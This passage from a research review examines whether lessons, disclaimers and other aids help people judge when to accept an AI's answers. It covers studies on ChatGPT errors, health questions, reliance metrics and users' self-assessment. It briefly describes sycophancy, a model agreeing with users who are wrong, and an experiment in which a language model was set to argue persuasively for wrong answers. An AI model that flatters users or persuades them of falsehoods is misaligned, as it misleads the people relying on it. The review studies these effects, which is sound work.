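Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

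The lesson was more specific than its title suggests. It listed mathematics and logic as weaknesses and included an example from the same competition's archive. But all eight puzzles involved mathematics or logic, so the warning applied equally to ChatGPT's four right answers and its four wrong ones. It gave students a reason to doubt every answer, but they had to check the reasoning to tell which answers were right.

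Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general distrust of ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced overreliance. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall by 7 points, and with so few students the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The study therefore can't rule out general distrust or show that such lessons fail to reduce overreliance. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

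The puzzles also show why Stringham and colleagues wanted a different measure. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%), so correctly distrusting ChatGPT usually gained them nothing. Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time.

Much longer training doesn't fully protect people from an AI's errors either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for one of the two groups. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the program, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

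### Lessons on questioning the answer

A lesson can also teach people what to do during a conversation with a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. It covered how language models produce text, why they make mistakes, and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. Students practiced in small groups for part of the workshop. They received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question.

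Two days later, 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that students could use or replace. The researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the students.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Used an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
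| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts was not significant, but the other three differences were. The effect on follow-up questions was by far the largest. Students who had attended the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, in that their judgments depended more on whether the prompt had included the necessary information.

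The workshop and the test covered different subjects, so students had to transfer what they had practiced. But the test still rewarded the same habits of revising prompts and asking again. The incomplete prompts also caused failures that students could fix by adding the missing information. The study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer to a complete prompt.

Differences between the classes could explain some of the results, because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The researchers had no measure of students' earlier ability in science. They also excluded 27 workshop students who missed the test, and these students may have differed from those who took it.

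Some failures depend on what the user has already said, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested a lesson about sycophancy on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in a survival situation, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this for two situations before the lesson and two after it.

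On average, a person's first ranking included about two items that were not in the experts' top six. People who started with more of these wrong items received advice that contained more of them, and their final rankings were worse when GPT-4o repeated their mistakes.

Everyone watched a short video on AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing prompts. The other learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

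The lesson on sycophancy did not reduce the share of people's wrong items that GPT-4o repeated, and it did not measurably improve their final rankings. But the odds that GPT-4o put a wrong item in the same position as the user were about three quarters lower than in the other group, which shows that the lesson affected how people wrote to the model. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the study can't show what people would gain from learning about it for the first time.

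Users can do more with a lesson of this kind than with a warning about chemistry questions, because they can't make a model better at chemistry but can ask for its ranking before revealing their own. The advice is most useful before the conversation starts, since a person who has already explained their view may find it harder to get an independent answer.

### Teaching people which questions to ask

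Health questions are a good subject for more selective lessons because a chatbot can be useful for some and risky for others. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested a short animation and a set of images that explained the difference. They randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see the animation, the images or neither, and analyzed the answers of 592 people, all of whom had used ChatGPT in the previous six months.

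Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). The lower-risk questions included what a blood test measures and how to put reliable health information in simpler words. The higher-risk ones were requests for ChatGPT to interpret a test result, advise on a specific treatment, or say whether someone's symptoms meant they should see a doctor.

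| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask the higher-risk questions, and the animation had the larger effect. Neither changed their willingness to ask other questions, even though both lowered their overall trust in ChatGPT. These participants limited their caution to the questions the lesson warned about, unlike the Estonian students, who became more suspicious of correct answers.

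The results may differ mainly because the categories were easy to use. People can tell that they are about to ask for a diagnosis, and they don't need to judge ChatGPT's answer to act on the lesson. The test was also easier, because participants rated typical examples of each category soon after learning about the categories. The researchers measured only what people intended to do, and they acknowledge that people often don't do what they intend.

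The trial also didn't check whether avoiding the higher-risk questions would lead to better decisions. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about symptoms benefits if they call a doctor instead, but may be worse off if they ask nobody. The researchers based the lesson on ChatGPT's abilities between November 2023 and May 2024, and on a general view of which questions are risky. A question can be risky because ChatGPT often gets it wrong or because a mistake would do serious harm. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make can be just as harmful.

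### What disclaimers do

A disclaimer takes much less effort to provide than a lesson, and many users of language models see one every day. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. For each of three cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, the students chose a diagnosis and then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

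Students given the warning changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases, and those without it in 15.3%. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. This seems likely, so the result may not apply to people who usually accept what a chatbot tells them. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so the trial could not show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

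Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the 400-person experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad. In one group, all the advice was followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The other groups saw advice with highlighted words, advice that implied the answer, or ordinary advice.

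The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is how often people followed correct advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

| | Took right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
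| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice but also seemed to make them take less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). It had no such effect on the jar estimates, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

The benefit on logic questions may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared ratios 12 times, counting three ways of defining reliance for the jars, and only one comparison was significant. It also isn't obvious how the disclaimer would have helped. It followed good and bad advice alike, so it could help only by making people check more carefully. But the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, and those who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on the advice than those who didn't.

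People learn to ignore constant warnings, so Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. The developer would then need to know which kinds of input the model tends to get wrong. For example, a chatbot could warn users who ask it to count the objects in a picture, but not those who ask it to translate a menu.

There is little direct evidence on whether such warnings work. In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues found that specific information about where an AI fails looked more promising than general warnings, but none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content in the same experiment. Ayre and colleagues compared higher-risk and lower-risk questions, but outside a chatbot and without answers to accept or reject. A fuller test would include right and wrong answers to questions that trigger the warning and to questions that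 don't. It could show whether people check answers that come with a warning more carefully and whether they become careless about the rest.

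## Why correct knowledge often leaves decisions unchanged

An accurate, well-taught lesson about an AI's weaknesses can still change nothing, because learning it is only the start. To decide better on a particular case, the user then has to:

1. recognize that the case belongs to a failure region,
2. recall the lesson about that region,
3. judge whether they are more likely to be right than the AI,
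4. have a better answer to give, and
5. find the effort of working it out worthwhile.

A failure at any step can leave the decision no better than before. If users completed each of the five steps 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would complete all five in about a third of the weak cases.

There is good evidence that people fail at the first step. In Stringham and colleagues' study, for instance, people seem to have applied a description of one exam subject to questions from another. It is plausible that people also fail at the second step, by forgetting the lesson, but this is almost untested. Experimenters usually test people soon after a lesson, and in the 2021 teaching study people often ignored their own lessons even though they could reread them during the test. To test forgetting properly, experimenters would need to bring people back after some weeks and let half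 of them look up the lessons.

Neither step can fully explain why correct knowledge often leaves decisions unchanged. Cabrera and colleagues removed both steps by having the software show a description of the AI's behavior beside every case from the six groups where the AI was weak, but people clearly corrected its errors in only one of those groups.

### What better decisions could have gained

Cabrera and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but their mix of cases allows it. Each participant saw 20 ordinary cases, of which the AI got 19 right, and ten weak cases, of which it got 3 right. Suppose a user accepts the AI's answer on every ordinary case and answers the weak cases alone, getting a share *h* of them right. Then

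team accuracy = (19 + 10h) / 30

The AI alone scores 22/30, or 73.3%, so the user beats it only if *h* is above 0.3. With two possible answers, as in the hotel-review task, a coin toss is right half the time, which is enough to beat the AI.

| What the user does on the ten weak cases | Expected right answers out of 30 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 22 | 73.3% |
| Tosses a coin between two answers | 24 | 80.0% |
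| Answers alone and gets 56% right, the unaided average on reviews | 24.6 | 82.0% |
| Reverses the AI's answer, where there are only two | 26 | 86.7% |
| Answers alone and gets 90% right, the unaided average on satellite images | 28 | 93.3% |

On satellite images, this policy could improve on people working alone by at most about 3 points, a gain too small for the experiment to detect. The possible gain on reviews was much larger, but people given descriptions reached only about 70%.

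Most of that shortfall probably came from the ordinary reviews. If unaided people were equally accurate on ordinary and weak reviews, the reported gains imply that people with descriptions got about 76% of the ordinary reviews right and 56% of the weak ones. They therefore did about as well on the weak reviews as people without AI. But they kept overruling the AI on ordinary reviews, where it was right 95% of the time, and each lost nearly four right answers as a result. Reversing the AI's answer on the weak reviews would have gained them only one or two.

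Still, people could have reversed the AI's answers without any skill at judging reviews. The experiment did not test why they didn't, but several explanations are possible. The descriptions did not suggest reversing, so a reader who learned that the AI was 20% accurate on some kind of review had to work out that the other answer was right 80% of the time. The reader could easily conclude instead that the AI's answer was worthless and ignore it. For short reviews, where the AI was 40% accurate, reversing would have been right only 60% of the time, hardly better than reading the review. People may also have doubted the descriptions, because the researchers had told them that the AI was 90% accurate overall.

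Seeing the AI fail may be more convincing than reading about it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss two-choice questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time. Nobody in these experiments read a description of the assistant's accuracy, so the comparison with written lessons is indirect.

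In a real product, users should rarely have to reverse an answer themselves. If a developer knew that a two-choice classifier was right only 20% of the time on some kind of review, they could program the software to reverse its answers for those reviews.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A low team score can mean that people accept too many or too few of the AI's answers, or that they accept the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to separate these losses. They assume that a person has an answer of their own, sees the AI's, and chooses between the two. The reliance level is

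γ = P(the final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They then define four scores:

- *R₀* is the better of two fixed policies, always using the AI's answer or always using one's own.
- *R* is the highest expected score from choosing case by case, using everything the person can see.
- *R_m* is the highest expected score for someone with the person's actual reliance level.
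- *B* is the person's actual score.

The two losses are shares of the possible gain, R − R₀:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80% of 60 ordinary questions and on 25% of 40 questions in a failure region. Always using the AI's answer gives 48 + 10 = 58 right answers, and never using it gives 42, so *R₀* is 58. Using it only on the ordinary questions gives 48 + 30 = 78, which is *R*, so the possible gain is 20 right answers.

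Suppose the person accepts 70 of the AI's answers, 50 on ordinary questions and 20 in the failure region, and can't spot the exceptions within either group. Their expected score is 62. The best way to accept 70 answers is to accept all 60 on ordinary questions and only 10 in the failure region, which would score 73. The reliance loss is therefore (78 − 73)/20 = 0.25, and the discrimination loss is (73 − 62)/20 = 0.55. Persuading this person to rely on the AI less in general could recover at most 5 right answers. To recover the other 11, they have to learn which answers to reject.

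The example also helps explain a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions find that most of the loss comes from overreliance, or accepting wrong advice. Someone who accepts 60 of the 100 answers above, but chooses them at random, scores about 52. Their reliance level is ideal, but they still accept many wrong answers and do worse than the AI alone.

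Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments. In one, run by Bansal, Wu and colleagues in 2021, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They accepted its answers somewhat too often, but this caused only a small loss. Almost all the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind. In another, Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that teaching them its weaknesses couldn't have raised team accuracy much above the AI's own, even if they had then made ideal choices about when to accept its answers.

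In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may help people rely on an AI about as often as they should without helping them recognize when to rely on it.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In the main analysis, nearly every case is unique, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows whose answer is right, which no lesson could teach. A second version groups similar cases, so the ideal decision-maker knows only whether the person or the AI usually does better in each group. That decision-maker's score is close to what a user would get after learning a complete set of regions perfectly. The researchers report that this version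 confirmed their conclusions. Neither version shows whether people misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own.

### Misjudging one's own chances

Someone who knows that an AI is right on 60% of a certain kind of question still has to decide whether they can do better. Raees and Papangelis list belief in one's own ability among the reasons people avoid using an AI.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied this belief in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), where 249 crowdworkers solved two batches of six multiple-choice logic problems. Participants answered each problem, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four problems in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right. The table groups participants by whether they underestimated or overestimated their score on the first batch.

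| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The researchers conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, but the way they formed the groups would produce a similar pattern whether or not that is true. Suppose two people both expect to get four problems right. One takes the AI's good advice and scores four, so their estimate counts as accurate. The other ignores it, scores two, and counts as overestimating themselves. Only their use of the AI put them in different groups. The last row also fits the researchers' explanation poorly, because people with too much faith in themselves should be good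 at keeping their right answers.

Half of the participants took a tutorial between the batches that gave them the correct answers to four problems and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. It rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, but this rise was not significant. The researchers suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought began to feel superior to the AI.

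Chance could explain much of this. People who do unusually well on six problems tend to do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The errors in their estimates would also tend to shrink, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch. The study therefore provides little evidence that correcting people's estimates of their own performance improves their decisions.

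Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, avoided the first problem by asking about confidence before showing the AI's answer. In their first study, 27 people did puzzles that involved finding the missing part of a visual pattern. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Their confidence was a poor basis for this choice, because it averaged 3.7 when only 37% of their unaided answers were right. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time and paid them for each correct answer. Even so, only 50% of their answers were right after they saw the AI's.

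Being good at a task doesn't seem to solve this problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compares teams of people answering questions with AI help and reports that a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little, and some weak ones relied on it too much. Users may therefore need to learn about their own strengths as well as the AI's. Schäfer and colleagues tested guidance that covered both, with some success.

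### Rejecting a wrong answer without having a right one

A user may correctly distrust the AI and still have no better answer, as happened to most of the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers. The second study by Cohen and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They gave 100 people ten hard visual puzzles, of which the AI solved six. People without the AI solved 25% of the puzzles. The best group, which saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, solved 60.5%.

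If people had known exactly which four of the AI's answers were wrong, and had solved those puzzles at the usual unaided rate, they would have scored about 70%. Perfect knowledge of the AI's failures would therefore have added only 9 or 10 points.

The researchers got almost the same improvement from a simple rule, which accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave it a much higher probability than the next most likely answer, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule scored 69.5% when applied to the best group's answers. It corrected 31% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for the participants, but it accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, compared with 76%. The researchers calculated the rule's score from existing data, so it still needs a test on new puzzles. As with the ordinary hotel reviews, people seem to have lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting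 wrong ones.

A third study, which tested 80 people on law school admission questions, shows that help can improve both kinds of decision. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
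| Answer and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group given ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the AI. A plausible reason is that readers could check a written argument against the question, which helped them find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one. On the visual puzzles, explanations from a language model had brought no such benefit. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error.

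### More agreement without more corrections

Other kinds of help make people follow an AI more without making them better at catching its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI gave advice based on photographs and technical data, and was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the data, and some saw written explanations.

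| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments and explanations as well | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by about 5 points because the AI was usually right and people followed it more. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reliance level went up, with no sign that people got better at discriminating between right and wrong advice. Across all four groups, people overruled the AI on about 31% of the cars, and about two thirds of those decisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

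Across the four groups, the change in how often people followed right advice was statistically significant, but the change in how often they overruled wrong advice was not. Each person saw 12 right answers and only four wrong ones, so the experiment was much less able to detect a change in corrections and may have missed one. In a separate comparison, showing the photograph and data assessments significantly reduced corrections, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

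When the separate assessments agreed with each other, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% compared with 70.8%) but to correct wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people treated agreement as proof but did not use the information in disagreement.

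The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. People were therefore wrong to treat agreement as proof, but ignoring disagreement did not make their decisions worse. The experiment can't show whether they would have used a warning sign that did predict errors, and nobody received feedback from which to learn what the sign meant.

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a similar response to agreement. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. A user who has learned that an AI is weak on some kind of case might likewise drop their doubts when a second system gives the same answer, although these studies did not test that.

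### Whether checking seems worth the effort

Even a user who could find a better answer may prefer to save time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats this as a matter of costs and benefits. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile if

(q − p) · v > c

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *q* is the chance of being right after checking, *v* is the value of a right answer to the user, and *c* is the cost of the effort. A lesson about a failure region lowers the user's estimate of *p* but changes neither *v* nor *c*. If the AI is right on 40% of some kind of case and checking would raise that to 70%, a right answer worth 10 cents makes checking worth 3 cents. Many people would not spend two minutes on a hard question for that.

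The paper's experiments support this account. When the bonus for a right answer went up, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found, in five experiments, that paying people for accuracy made them rely on AI less and overrule it more. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right. Declining to answer is useful when someone doubts the AI but has no better answer, but most of the experiments on teaching AI errors didn't allow it.

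Cabrera and colleagues paid participants a fixed $2. They considered a bonus but decided that people were trying hard enough without one, since unaided participants got 56% of the reviews right, compared with 51% in an earlier study that paid a bonus. This shows that people made an effort when they had no AI, but they may not have tried as hard when an answer was already on the screen. Mishra and colleagues also paid a fixed amount, so some of their participants may have seen little reason to look for the AI's errors.

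The writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues suggests that attention matters too. Most participants noticed spelling or grammar mistakes in some suggestions, which are usually easy to fix. Some people corrected the mistakes and others avoided those suggestions, yet some mistakes seem to have ended up in the letters. In interviews, people said they chose suggestions mainly for their style and how well they fitted the sentence. They had at most 20 minutes to write the letter and may have been concentrating on what to say, but the researchers did not measure attention or vary the time limit.

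These studies make it likely that some users know about a weakness and don't bother to act on it. None of them combined a reward with a lesson about the particular kinds of cases where an AI fails, so this explanation is untested for the kind of teaching AI users would receive. Money alone is also not enough, since He and colleagues paid 10 pence for every right answer and participants still scored 57%, 10 points below the AI.

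### Bad lessons and insensitive measures

Stringham and colleagues interpret the disappointing results more hopefully. They suggest that the lessons may have been inaccurate, or that people may have learned something that team accuracy does not measure. They add that the same study run with two different models could lead to opposite conclusions about teaching, because one model may have many more failure patterns for users to learn.

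Inaccurate lessons may well explain the null result for GPT-3.5 on exam questions, but they can't explain the results of Cabrera and colleagues. The descriptions in that study were accurate by design, because the researchers had decided in advance how often the AI would be right on each weak group. People still showed no clear improvement on five of the six groups.

The same experiment gives direct evidence that overall accuracy is an insensitive measure. Descriptions clearly helped people with the woodpeckers, but only five of the 30 images were woodpeckers, so overall accuracy on birds was not significantly better than with the AI's answers alone. A group where the AI is weak may be rarer still. If it makes up one case in 13 and a lesson raises accuracy there by 20 points, overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. Mishra and colleagues calculated that with 240 people they could reliably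 detect an average difference of 3.7 points. Detecting 1.5 points would take roughly 1,500 people.

Scoring the weak cases separately is therefore better, but it doesn't show why a lesson failed. To find out, researchers could ask people to estimate, before each decision, the AI's chance of being right and their own.

| What happens on weak cases after an accurate lesson | Likely problem |
|---|---|
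| People still expect the AI to be right | They did not understand, recognize or recall the lesson |
| They doubt the AI but wrongly think they would do even worse | They misjudge their own chances |
| They think they could do better but accept the AI's answer | Checking doesn't seem worth the effort |
| They reject the AI's answer and give another wrong one | They have no better answer |

Showing half of the participants the lesson beside the case would help separate people who didn't understand the lesson from those who didn't recall it or recognize that it applied. Paying some participants more for right answers would test whether lack of effort is the problem.

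Biswas and colleagues used a similar design, measuring people's confidence in the AI and in themselves along with their decisions. Both kinds of confidence predicted whether people let the AI answer, but the participants had learned about the AI only from experience, not from lessons. Asking about confidence before every decision may make people think harder than usual, so such a study would need a comparison group that isn't asked.
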